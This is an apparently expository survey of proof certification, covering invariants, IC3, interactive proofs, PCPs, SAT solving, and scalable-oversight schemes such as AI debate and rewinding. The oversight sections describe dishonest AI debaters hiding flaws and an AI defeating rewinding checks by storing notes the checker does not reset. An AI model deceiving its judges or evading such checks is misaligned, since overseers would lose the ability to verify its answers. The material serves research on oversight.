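Each of the three conditions is a claim about every state. If a state has n bits and an efficient test recognises valid steps, a single step that leaves I is a short witness that the step condition fails. Checking an invariant is therefore a coNP question. The invariant replaces a claim about runs of any length with three claims that certain formulas are tautologies. A complete certificate must also include proofs of these three claims.

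These proofs can be very easy. In Bradley's first loop, adding x ≥ 0 to y ≥ 1 gives y + x ≥ 1, so the multipliers in Farkas's lemma are both 1. But for a large chip, the tautologies may have no short proof in the solver's proof system. When programs have unlimited memory, no certificate format covers every program that never outputs 0, so some correct programs have no invariant that a mechanical checker can confirm.

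Some safe systems probably have no short invariant, even when they are finite. Deciding whether a computer with n bits of memory can reach a bad state is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Deciding whether it is safe is equally hard, because swapping the yes and no answers to a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem.

Suppose every safe system had an invariant of polynomial length that we could check in coNP. Unsafe systems have no inductive invariant at all, so a system would be safe exactly when

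there is a short I such that, for every state and every step, the three conditions hold.

This question is in Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so all of PSPACE would be in Σ₂ᵖ. Because PSPACE contains the whole hierarchy, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, contrary to what most complexity theorists believe. The argument applies to any language for invariants in which the check is in coNP, even a more expressive one.

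### Why short invariants are hard to find

An invariant can also be short and still hard to find. How hard depends on what the search has to start from.

*Complexity and algorithms for monomial and clausal predicate abstraction* (Lahiri and Qadeer, 2009) starts from a given list of candidate conditions. If the invariant must join some of them using only "and" or only "or", deciding whether one exists is no harder than checking a program that already has its invariants. The result requires a logic that can express what must be true before a step for a given condition to be true after it.

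When conditions are joined with "and", a method called Houdini starts with the whole list and deletes any condition that fails. Suppose the list for Bradley's first loop is x ≥ 0, y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 5. All three hold at the start, but the state x = 5, y = 5 satisfies all three and leads to y = 10, so Houdini deletes y ≤ 5. The other two then pass. A deletion never loses an inductive invariant, because the failing step starts in a state that satisfies every condition still on the list and ends in one that violates the deleted condition. No combination of those conditions that includes the deleted one can therefore be inductive.

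The problem is harder without such restrictions. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2019) proves that deciding whether a finite system has an invariant made of polynomially many clauses is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. This strengthens an earlier hardness result by Lahiri and Qadeer for more general templates.

The proof starts from a question of the form "is there a y such that φ(y, x) is true for every x?", where x and y have k bits each. It builds a system that goes through every y in order, tries every x for each, and enters a bad state if every y has failed for some x. The system is safe exactly when a good y exists. If v is the first good one, the invariant is that the system is not in the bad state and that, until the search has succeeded,

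- y is at most v, and
- y is below v if some x has already failed for it.

This takes at most 2k + 1 clauses, but writing them requires knowing v, and checking them requires confirming that φ(v, x) is true for every x.

Feldman and colleagues also studied algorithms that cannot read the program. Such an algorithm is given the starting states and the bad states. It can get information about the program's steps only by choosing conditions α and β and checking whether every step from a state that satisfies α leads to one that satisfies β. For systems with 2k + 3 bits, every algorithm of this kind needs at least 2ᵏ checks in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power between checks. With 63 bits, the worst case is more than a billion checks.

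A "no" can rest on a single step, which depends on φ for only one pair of y and x. The proof uses a φ for which the answer is "yes" only when earlier answers already force it, so a "yes" reveals nothing new. After fewer than 2ᵏ answers, the algorithm cannot tell whether a good y exists. Some y still has no known values, so it could be good, but every y has at least one unknown value, so all of them could fail.

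Unlike this bound, the Σ₂ᵖ result also applies to methods that read the code, so unless P = NP, no efficient method can always tell whether a short invariant exists.

### How IC3 builds an invariant from failed checks

One of the most successful methods for hardware is *IC3*, which Aaron Bradley published in 2010. In *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, Een, Mishchenko and Brayton called it the first truly new algorithm of its type since 2003. Their simplified version gave it its other name, PDR.

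IC3 maintains a series of sets of states called *frames*. F₀ contains the starting states, and each later frame Fᵢ contains at least every state that the system can reach in i steps or fewer. A solver looks for a state in the last frame, Fₖ, that can reach a bad state in one step. If it finds one, IC3 tries to show that the system cannot reach that state in k steps or fewer. If IC3 succeeds, it removes the state from Fₖ.

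A counter holds a number from 0 to 7. It starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, going from 6 back to 0 and from 7 to 1. The bad state is 7. Each new frame initially contains every number except 7.

| Check | Result | What IC3 does |
|---|---|---|
| Can F₁ step to 7? | Yes, from 5 | F₀ cannot step to 5, so it removes 4, 5 and 6 from F₁ |
| Can F₁ = {0, 1, 2, 3} step to 7? | No | It opens F₂. "Below 4" does not carry over, because 2 steps to 4 |
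| Can F₂ step to 7? | Yes, from 5 | It looks for a way to reach 5 from F₁ |
| Can F₁ step to 5? | Yes, from 3 | F₀ cannot step to 3, so it removes all odd numbers from F₁ |
| Can F₁ = {0, 2} step to 5? | No | It removes all odd numbers from F₂ |
| Can F₂ = {0, 2, 4, 6} step to 7? | No | It opens F₃. "Even" carries over, so F₃ = F₂ |

When two neighbouring frames are equal, no step leads out of the set of states they describe, so that set is an inductive invariant. Here the invariant is "the number is even". If the search had traced 5 back to the starting state, it would have found a real run to the bad state instead.

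IC3 removed 4 and 6 along with 5 because it *generalises*. In binary, 5 is 101. IC3 drops bits one at a time, as long as the larger set that results contains no starting state and no state in the previous frame can step into it. Without generalisation, it might have to remove an exponential number of states one by one. But here IC3 dropped the last two bits of 101, which gave "below 4". That is true only for the first step, so IC3 needed an extra frame. Dropping the first two bits would have given "even" immediately.

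IC3 can also need fewer checks because it tests small conditions against a frame, rather than testing only complete candidate invariants. Feldman and colleagues constructed systems for which a simplified version of IC3 needs only a polynomial number of checks, while every method that tests only complete candidates needs exponentially many. Few other guarantees of this kind exist. Feldman and Shoham (2022), in *Invariant Inference with Provable Complexity from the Monotone Theory*, later gave algorithms with proved limits on the number of solver calls.

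### Eleven person-years for one kernel

For complicated software, people have had to find most of the invariants themselves. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,500 lines of code. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code meets its specification. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.

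The proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and programming the kernel. People wrote 165,000 lines of proof by hand. The often-quoted figures of 200,000 lines and 20 person-years include automatically generated proofs and reusable libraries, as microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) points out.

The proof contains more than 150 invariants. One is that the idle thread, which runs when there is nothing else to do, is always in the idle state and no other thread ever is. Another is that if one object refers to a second, there is a way back from the second to the first. The kernel relies on this when it deletes an object and has to clear every reference to it. Establishing invariants took more than six of the 11 person-years. Verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects, after earlier use of the kernel had revealed 16.

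The work of verifying a system may grow faster than its size. microkerneldude cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement. If so, splitting a system into ten equal, independent parts would reduce the work to about a tenth. But the seL4 kernel does not split this way, because almost every part is connected to every other.

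### Invariants proposed by language models

A language model can read a program and propose an invariant, and a solver can then check the three conditions. A wrong proposal wastes time, but it cannot lead to a false proof if the solver is sound.

Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o the loop with a and j. The model's invariant included the bounds on a but left out j ≤ m + 1, so it allowed the state m = 1, j = 5 and a = 4, where the loop ends with a too large. When they told the model only that its invariant was too weak, it replaced the bounds on a with −m ≤ a ≤ m, which is not inductive. Their tool, LORIS, instead prompts the model to write out its argument, translates the steps into formulas and tests each with a solver. This exposed the false step "j > m, so j = m + 1", and the model added the missing bound.

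Two more experiments used C programs. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) first used a symbolic method to try simple comparisons between variables, then ran openly available models on a single local machine. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used longer programs, many with several loops or functions, and compared the results with those of UAutomizer, a leading verifier that uses no language model.

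| Experiment and model | Programs | Solved | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 460 | 445 (97%) | Two earlier model-based tools solved 414 and 409 |
| Pirzada and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | 499 | 431 (86%) | The symbolic method solved 75 without a model |
| Wei and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 866 | 710 (82%) | UAutomizer alone solved all but one of the 710 |

LORIS solved 445 programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of individual runs succeeded. The model's first attempt failed in all five runs for 140 of these programs, so the feedback made a large difference. The feedback helped less when the model got the program's overall behavior wrong, for instance by treating an unreachable branch as reachable.

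*Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports that, on an older set of 133 short programs, the verifier ESBMC solved 68 without a language model and the best system with GPT-4 solved 107. Reasoning models with a solver have now solved all 133, according to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), so this set can no longer distinguish between good systems.

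With a limit of 60 seconds per program, GPT-5.2's proposals solved 21 programs that UAutomizer could not. With 500 seconds, that advantage shrank to the single program in the table, so the model mostly made proofs faster. It did better on a separate set of problems that UAutomizer had failed to solve in ten minutes, solving 24 of them.

Wei and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the solver timed out. Only seven proposals were wrong, but 23 repeated the claim to be proved, exactly or almost exactly, and nine were trivial bounds. The models easily produced true statements but had much more difficulty producing ones that helped the proof.

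The gains over conventional tools are clearer for hardware. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose how IC3 generalises. In one example, two copies of a controller receive partly different inputs but must finish at the same time. Conventional IC3 produced the candidate invariant that the last bit of the first copy's state is 0, which is true after one step but false later, like "below 4" for the counter. The language model produced the candidate that both copies are always in the same state. With a one-hour limit, the system solved ten of 14 hardware problems, including four that none of three other model checkers could solve.

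Su and colleagues used counterexamples to induction as feedback for a model and proved that two small processor cores, NERV and PicoRV32, comply with a formal specification of the RISC-V instruction set. To their knowledge, no earlier model checker had proved this. The proofs use simpler substitutes for the multiplication and division instructions.

*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar method to protocols that let several computers coordinate. It found invariants for all 29 protocols tested, including a complex variant of the agreement protocol Paxos on which all four other tools had failed. The search produced only candidate invariants, but a separate proof system then confirmed that they are inductive for protocol instances of any size.

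## Can questioning or spot checks replace a long certificate?

Questioning a powerful prover can replace a long certificate if the checker accepts a tiny risk of error. For example, suppose the prover claims that two networks have different structures. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, relabels its points at random and asks the prover which network it picked. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the structures differ, but if they are the same, the relabelled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

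Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such *interactive proofs* in 1985. The checker uses random numbers and runs in polynomial time, so the exchange is short. Every true claim must have a prover that can convince the checker, and no prover, however powerful, may convince it of a false claim except with a small probability.

### The sum-check protocol

A formula is unsatisfiable if the number of assignments that satisfy it is zero. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic methods for interactive proof systems*, presented a technique that lets a checker confirm such a count without doing the counting. It starts by turning the formula into a polynomial. For values 0 and 1, "x or y" has the same value as x + y − xy. The formula (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) becomes

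g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz)(1 − yz).

The polynomial g is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so summing g over all eight assignments gives the count, 2. All calculations use remainders on division by a prime above 8, here 17. Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has a value when x is 5.

In the first round, the prover adds up g over the four settings of y and z and sends the result, a polynomial in x. The checker adds the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1 and compares the sum with the claimed count. It then picks a random x from 0 to 16, and the prover has to justify the polynomial's value there by repeating the process for y and then z. At the end all three variables have numbers, so the checker can calculate g itself.

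| Step | Honest prover, claiming 2 | Cheating prover, claiming 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | −x² + x + 1 | 3x² − 2x + 8 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 8 + 9 = 17, remainder 0 |
| Value at the random x = 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Second message | 4y² + 7y + 2 | 7y² − 8y + 3 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 13 = 15 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Value at the random y = 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Third message | −z² + 7z + 10 | 4z² − z + 6 |
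| Values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 16 = 26, remainder 9 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| Value at the random z = 6 | 16 | 8 |
| The checker's own g(5, 4, 6) | 16 | 16 |
| Decision | accept | reject |

The cheating prover passes every addition test and fails only at the end. Its first message is a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at x = 2 and x = 3. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points. If the checker had picked 2 or 3, the prover could have sent true messages from then on and passed the final test. The same can happen in each later round, so the chance that the lie goes undetected over the three rounds is at most 3 × 2/17, or about 35%.

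A larger prime makes the chance of error negligible. The degree of each message is at most the number of clauses that mention its variable, so the chance of error is at most the total number of mentions divided by the prime. For 100 variables and 400 three-part clauses, that is 1,200 divided by a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²⁷. The prover sends 1,300 numbers, about 16 kilobytes, whereas a truth table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) verifies the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle.

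The checker must choose each number only after receiving the message, because a prover who knew that x would be 5 could send a false polynomial with the right value at 5. A record of the exchange is not a certificate, since it convinces only someone who trusts that the numbers were random.

Lund and colleagues used the technique to show that every question in the polynomial hierarchy has an interactive proof. Adi Shamir soon extended this to all of PSPACE. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible exchanges and work out the best prover's chance of success, so interactive proofs cover exactly the questions in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE. A checker can therefore confirm that a finite system never reaches a bad state even if the system has no short inductive invariant. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker that certifies its results interactively.

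### What the exchange costs

The sum-check protocol saves work only for the checker. To produce its first message, the prover has to sum g over every setting of the other variables. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* that this essentially means computing the whole truth table. The prover has to do so even when the formula has a refutation of a few lines.

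The protocol also takes one round per variable, and a fixed number of rounds is probably not enough. Theorists can compress any exchange with a fixed number of rounds into one random question and one short answer, which is almost a short certificate. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved in 1987 that if every question in coNP had such an exchange, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

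Questioning probably cannot shrink ordinary certificates to a few bits either. Suppose a question has an interactive proof in which the prover sends only b bits. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson showed in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (2002) that the opposite question then has a constant-round proof whose complexity is exponential only in b. If b were about log n for satisfiability, every question in coNP would have a constant-round proof, which would again collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

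### Proofs that need only a few glances

Spot checks do not work on an ordinary proof, because a single bad line can make it invalid. Someone who reads 100 random lines out of a million has a one in 10,000 chance of finding that line. A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, uses an encoding that spreads every error throughout the proof. It relies on a fact also used in the sum-check protocol, that two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points. So if a proof lists a polynomial's values at many points, switching to a different low-degree polynomial changes almost all of them.

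The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that every certificate for a question in NP can be efficiently encoded so that a checker can test it by reading three bits at random positions. Correct encodings always pass. If the claim is false, any text fails the test with at least some fixed probability. If that probability were 10%, 200 repetitions would miss a false claim less than once in a billion times.

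Somebody still has to write the whole proof, and the encoding is longer than the original. For the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, spot checking would reduce the reading but not the computing or the storage. The text must also be fixed before the checker chooses where to look, because a prover who makes up each bit on demand can fit it to the questions so far.

One remedy is for the checker to question two provers who cannot communicate with each other, then compare their answers. Fortnow recalls proving with László Babai and Carsten Lund that two such provers can convince a checker of any true claim that has a certificate of up to exponential length, a result known as MIP = NEXP.

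Czerner and colleagues used two provers to certify resolution refutations that a solver had already found. Their protocol, ResCertify, encodes the list of clauses and the two parents of each derived clause as polynomials, and the checker asks for their values at random points. The checker's running time grows with the size of the formula but only with the logarithm of the refutation's length. In tests on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables, the checker was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional one on the larger formulas. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver that found the refutation.

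The tested version omits one part of the protocol, so it does not check that the polynomials have the right form. It also does not work with DRAT, the format of the Pythagorean triple proof. The lower bounds for resolution still apply, because the provers have to process the whole refutation.

### Two provers who compete

If two provers disagree, a much simpler protocol works for any claim in coNP. One prover claims that every input passes. The opponent names an input that fails, and the checker tests it. If the opponent names none, the checker accepts. This takes one move and no algebra, but the opponent's silence is evidence only if the opponent would have found a flaw if one existed. For example, users of Java's library did not report the midpoint bug for about nine years.

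Claims with more quantifiers need more moves. To test whether a formula has a shorter equivalent, one prover names a shorter formula and the other looks for an assignment on which the two formulas differ. Competing provers with unlimited computing power can settle every question in PSPACE using polynomially many moves.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue for different answers. A person judges which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that the judge can supervise answers too hard to assess directly.

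Their example of counting primes shows how a debate can narrow a large claim to a small one. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the three, which is wrong, and she says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. He challenges the two, and she says one in {13, 14} and one in {15, 16}. After one more challenge she has to say that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 5. For numbers of up to 100 bits this takes about 100 splits, but Bob must know how many primes each half contains.

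Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where this is true. In their experiment, the judge was a program that classified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that large-scale training for mathematics has since used a similar scheme, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

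Debate also works when the judge is a black box. The sum-check protocol does not, because the checker has to calculate g at points such as x = 5. A person can judge a contract with a certain clause (x = 1) or without it (x = 0), but can't judge one where x = 5. In oracle terms, the proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Fortnow reports a new oracle relative to which some problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently have no interactive proof.

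#### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. One debater writes out its whole argument, the other points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more time than the original computation takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person checking a long contract drafted by a language model would have to judge only a fixed number of sentences.

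This works only if people could have checked the whole argument given enough time, and if the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. When judgements vary from person to person, the result must also not be too sensitive to them. If changing every judgement's probability by at most δ changes the final answer's probability by less than Kδ, the number of judgements needed grows with K². Suppose a plan is acceptable only if each of 1,000 independent judgements is favourable. Lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance of approval to 37%, so K is above 600 and the method saves nothing over checking all 1,000 judgements. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of one judgement, though the version of the theorem machine-checked in Lean uses different constants.

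Human judges can also be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the classical theory treats the checker as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly.

#### Flaws that neither side can find

If the debaters do not write out the full argument, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a product of two huge primes is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. A fast primality test shows both debaters that she is wrong somewhere, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which range to challenge.

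*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's subclaims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will usually pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as each claim has few subclaims.

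The theorem covers questions for which both answers have proofs that people could check, the counterpart of NP ∩ coNP with human judgement as an oracle. An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim, and her argument must be *stable*. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. If two thirds of studies support a drug, "most studies support it" is stable with ρ = 4. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are not stable enough. It also limits false answers only on average over many questions, whereas the sum-check protocol's error bound holds for every formula.

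The original version of the theorem was wrong because it used a different definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and co-authored the July 2026 version.

Stability is a serious restriction for claims of correctness. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims, the errors can fall on different ones, so ρ = q. The proved bound on the work in a debate with d levels contains the factor ρ^(2d+2), but the full argument has only about q^d steps. With two subclaims per claim and 20 levels, the argument has about a million steps, while that factor alone is more than four trillion. The method can save work when many pieces of evidence independently support a conclusion, which is not the case for a proof that a program handles every case.

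### Checking without an honest opponent

Debate assumes that one side argues for the truth, which is hard to guarantee if both debaters are AI systems that nobody trusts. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) returns to a single prover for computations that consult a black box, such as a human judge. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this approach more efficient by using the checker's control over the computer on which an AI system runs. The checker can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another. The system then has no record of the first question, so it cannot fit its second answer to it. Rewinding replaces the two isolated provers, but it fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the checker does not reset.

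The method requires the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the black box's answers change. The prover supplies an encoded form of all the answers it claims to have received and proves that they lead to the claimed result. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of these answers must be wrong, so checking a few times 1/ε of them at random is likely to reveal a wrong one. In an experiment with a digit classifier as the black box, the checker consulted it about 76 times. Running the largest computation directly would have taken 2²⁶ consultations (about 67 million).

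"Every input passes" is not robust in this sense, because a single changed answer reverses the result. With N inputs, ε would have to be below 1/N, and the sample would be as large as the full test. The sum-check protocol avoids this problem because its checker can read the formula.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to produce an answer and then convince a fixed checker that the answer is right. They call a model *self-proving* if it usually does both on questions from a given distribution. The checker's guarantee, however, covers every question and every model, so a wrong answer is unlikely to pass even if the model is usually wrong.

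The experiment asked a small language model with 6.3 million parameters for the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 60 the answer is 12, and the proof is the pair −2 and 3, because −2 × 84 + 3 × 60 = 12. Every common divisor of 84 and 60 divides the left side, and therefore 12, so none can be larger than 12. The checker also confirms that 12 divides both numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
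|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none required |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model that learned only from finished proofs was right almost every time but could prove only about three fifths of its answers. Showing it the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, which calculates the proof, closed most of the gap between correct and proven answers. Rewards for accepted proofs also helped, but that training took four million rounds.

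In this experiment, the model sends its proof as an ordinary short certificate in one message, and the checker asks no questions. The definition also allows longer exchanges, such as the sum-check protocol, but the experiment did not test whether a model can learn one. Each task also needs its own trained model and its own checker, which people have to design and prove sound.

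## How hard is certification on typical instances?

The coNP-completeness of tautology is a fact about worst cases. If NP ≠ coNP, every proof system lacks short proofs for some tautologies, but there might be only one such formula among the billions of each length. A chip designer can't infer from completeness whether the formula for a particular chip is one of them. To learn what is typical, we have to study the formulas people want to check, or random formulas, whose typical properties we can calculate.

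### Formulas from industry

In *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, Nordström (2015) reports that satisfiability solvers can handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, often in close to linear time. But even the best solvers fail on some formulas with only a few hundred variables.

Most leading solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. The solver sets a variable, works out which other values this forces, and continues until some clause can no longer be true. It then combines the clauses behind this conflict into a new clause, which keeps the solver from repeating the mistake.

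Suppose a large formula contains these four clauses:

not a or b
not a or c
not b or not c or d
not b or not d

The solver has already set 50 other variables and now makes a true. The first two clauses force b and c to be true. The third then forces d to be true, but the fourth forces it to be false. Resolving the third and fourth clauses gives "not b or not c", and resolving this with the first two leaves "not a". The conflict does not depend on the 50 earlier choices, so a must be false whatever they are, and the solver never has to try a = true again.

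*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) covers 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The winner solved 327 (82%), finding satisfying assignments for 173 and proving 154 unsatisfiable. An "unsatisfiable" answer counted only if a formally verified checker accepted the solver's proof within 45,000 seconds. For these formulas, the difference in how hard the two answers are to certify is therefore much smaller than in the worst case. Some difference remains because checking a proof takes roughly as long as finding it, while checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula.

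The 2026 competition used a different set of formulas. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by one of the winning teams, the best results were:

| Hardware | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| 800 cores | 200 seconds | 301 |

The 800-core system had five times as much total computing time per formula as the 32-core system, but solved only one more formula. The extra hardware mostly produced answers faster. The unsolved formulas seem to be much harder than the solved ones.

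Nobody has a full explanation of why CDCL works so well. A solver's run on an unsatisfiable formula yields a resolution refutation, so the unsatisfiable industrial formulas it solves must have fairly short refutations. This may be because they have refutations that use only short clauses. With n variables there are fewer than (3n)ʷ clauses of at most w literals, so a refutation that uses only such clauses needs at most (3n)ʷ steps. But for a million variables and w = 3 this bound is 2.7 × 10¹⁹, which is far too weak to explain a running time close to linear.

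It is easier to explain why solvers fail on some small formulas. Take a table with n rows and n columns, mark four cells in each row and column, and then mark one extra cell. Each marked cell is a variable. The formula requires at least half of the variables in every row to be true and at least half in every column to be false. The row with five marked cells therefore needs at least three true variables, and the column with five needs at least three false ones. In total, the formula requires at least 2n + 1 true variables and 2n + 1 false ones, but it has only 4n + 1 variables (201 when n = 50), so it is unsatisfiable. Spence and Van Gelder found these formulas very hard for CDCL solvers, and Mikša and Nordström proved that their resolution refutations are exponentially long if the marked cells are well spread out.

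Solvers can avoid some of these limits by adding other methods. The 2026 winners on one core and on 32 cores both used Satsuma, a tool for *symmetry breaking*. If several pigeons are interchangeable, for example, Satsuma can add clauses that fix their order, so the solver does not check every rearrangement separately.

The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 will not replace these solvers. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that "It will never beat CDCL", though some researchers have discussed whether a version of it could help in practice. He added that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P = NP.

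### Random formulas

Random formulas have none of the structure that engineers build into a chip. Each formula consists of m clauses chosen at random, each with three of n variables or their negations. Statistical physics calculations predict that such formulas change from almost certainly satisfiable to almost certainly unsatisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Nordström says 4.5 is enough to make them almost certainly unsatisfiable.

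Well above this threshold, a program that answers "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula is almost always right, but its answer certifies nothing because it would be the same for the rare satisfiable formula. A *refutation algorithm* must answer "unsatisfiable" on most random formulas but never on a satisfiable one.

Certifying that a random 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable is easy if it has enough clauses. In a formula with n variables and m clauses, about 3m/(2n) clauses contain a given variable x without a "not". If x is false, each of them becomes a random two-literal clause. An efficient algorithm can decide formulas made of two-literal clauses, and random ones are almost certainly unsatisfiable once they have more clauses than variables. If x is true, the same argument applies to the clauses that contain "not x". So about 2n²/3 clauses are enough for an efficient refutation.

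Better methods use matrices and need only about n^1.5 clauses. In 2006 Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek proved that short certificates almost certainly exist once there are about n^1.4 clauses, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

| Number of clauses | For n = 10,000, ignoring constants | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.27n | under 42,700 | Almost certainly satisfiable, according to the prediction |
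| From 4.27n to n^1.4 | 42,700 to 398,000 | Almost certainly unsatisfiable, but no short certificates are known |
| From n^1.4 to n^1.5 | 398,000 to 1,000,000 | Short certificates exist, but no efficient way to find them is known |
| Above n^1.5 | over 1,000,000 | Efficient algorithms find certificates |

The certificate of Feige, Kim and Ofek has three parts. The first is a count showing that every assignment makes about half of all literals true, an average of 1.5 per clause. The second is a matrix calculation showing that no assignment can give many more than three quarters of the clauses both a true and a false literal. If an assignment satisfies every clause, at least about a quarter of the clauses must therefore have three true literals. Because the average is 1.5, almost no clauses can then have exactly two, so nearly every clause has an odd number of true literals, either one or three.

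The third part is a large collection of small sets of clauses, where the clauses in each set cannot all have an odd number of true literals. The simplest such set is (x or y or z) and (x or y or not z). Under any assignment, one of these clauses has exactly one more true literal than the other, so they cannot both have an odd number. If the collection contains enough sets with little overlap, every assignment gives too many clauses an even number of true literals to satisfy the formula. Checking the sets is easy, but finding them is hard because, in a formula with n^1.4 clauses, each set may need to contain about n^0.2 clauses.

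### Finding a good solution and proving there is no better one

Certifying can be hard even when optimising is trivial. If a random formula on n variables has many clauses per variable, the best assignment satisfies barely more than 7/8 of them, and a random assignment does about as well. But Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, cite evidence that with fewer than about n^1.5 clauses, no efficient algorithm can certify that every assignment violates at least one clause. The evidence is that the *sum-of-squares hierarchy*, a large family of methods, cannot do so.

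Bandeira and colleagues found a similar gap in the *Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem*, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets. We can think of it as splitting n people into two groups. Each pair i and j has a random score Wᵢⱼ, with mean 0 and variance 1/n, which counts in favour of the split if they are in the same group and against it if they are not. If xᵢ is 1/√n for people in one group and −1/√n for people in the other, the task is to maximise

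Σ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, summed over all i and j.

For large n, the maximum is almost certainly close to 1.526. In 2018 Andrea Montanari gave an efficient algorithm that finds a split with a value as close to this as we like, assuming a widely believed conjecture from physics. The split is a short witness that the maximum is at least as high as its value.

To certify an upper limit, we can let the xᵢ be any numbers whose squares add to 1. The maximum is then the largest eigenvalue of the table W, which is easy to compute. Every actual split is still allowed, so no split can have a value above the eigenvalue. For example, if each pair among three people has a score of −1, the best split gives 2/3. The eigenvalue is 1, reached at x = (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), where the third person belongs to neither group. For large random tables, the eigenvalue is about 2.

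Bandeira and colleagues give evidence that no efficient method can certify a limit lower than 2. They construct tables that seem random but contain a hidden split worth more than 1.9. If a method could usually certify a limit of 1.9 for random tables, it could tell these tables apart from truly random ones, because it could not certify a limit that is false for them.

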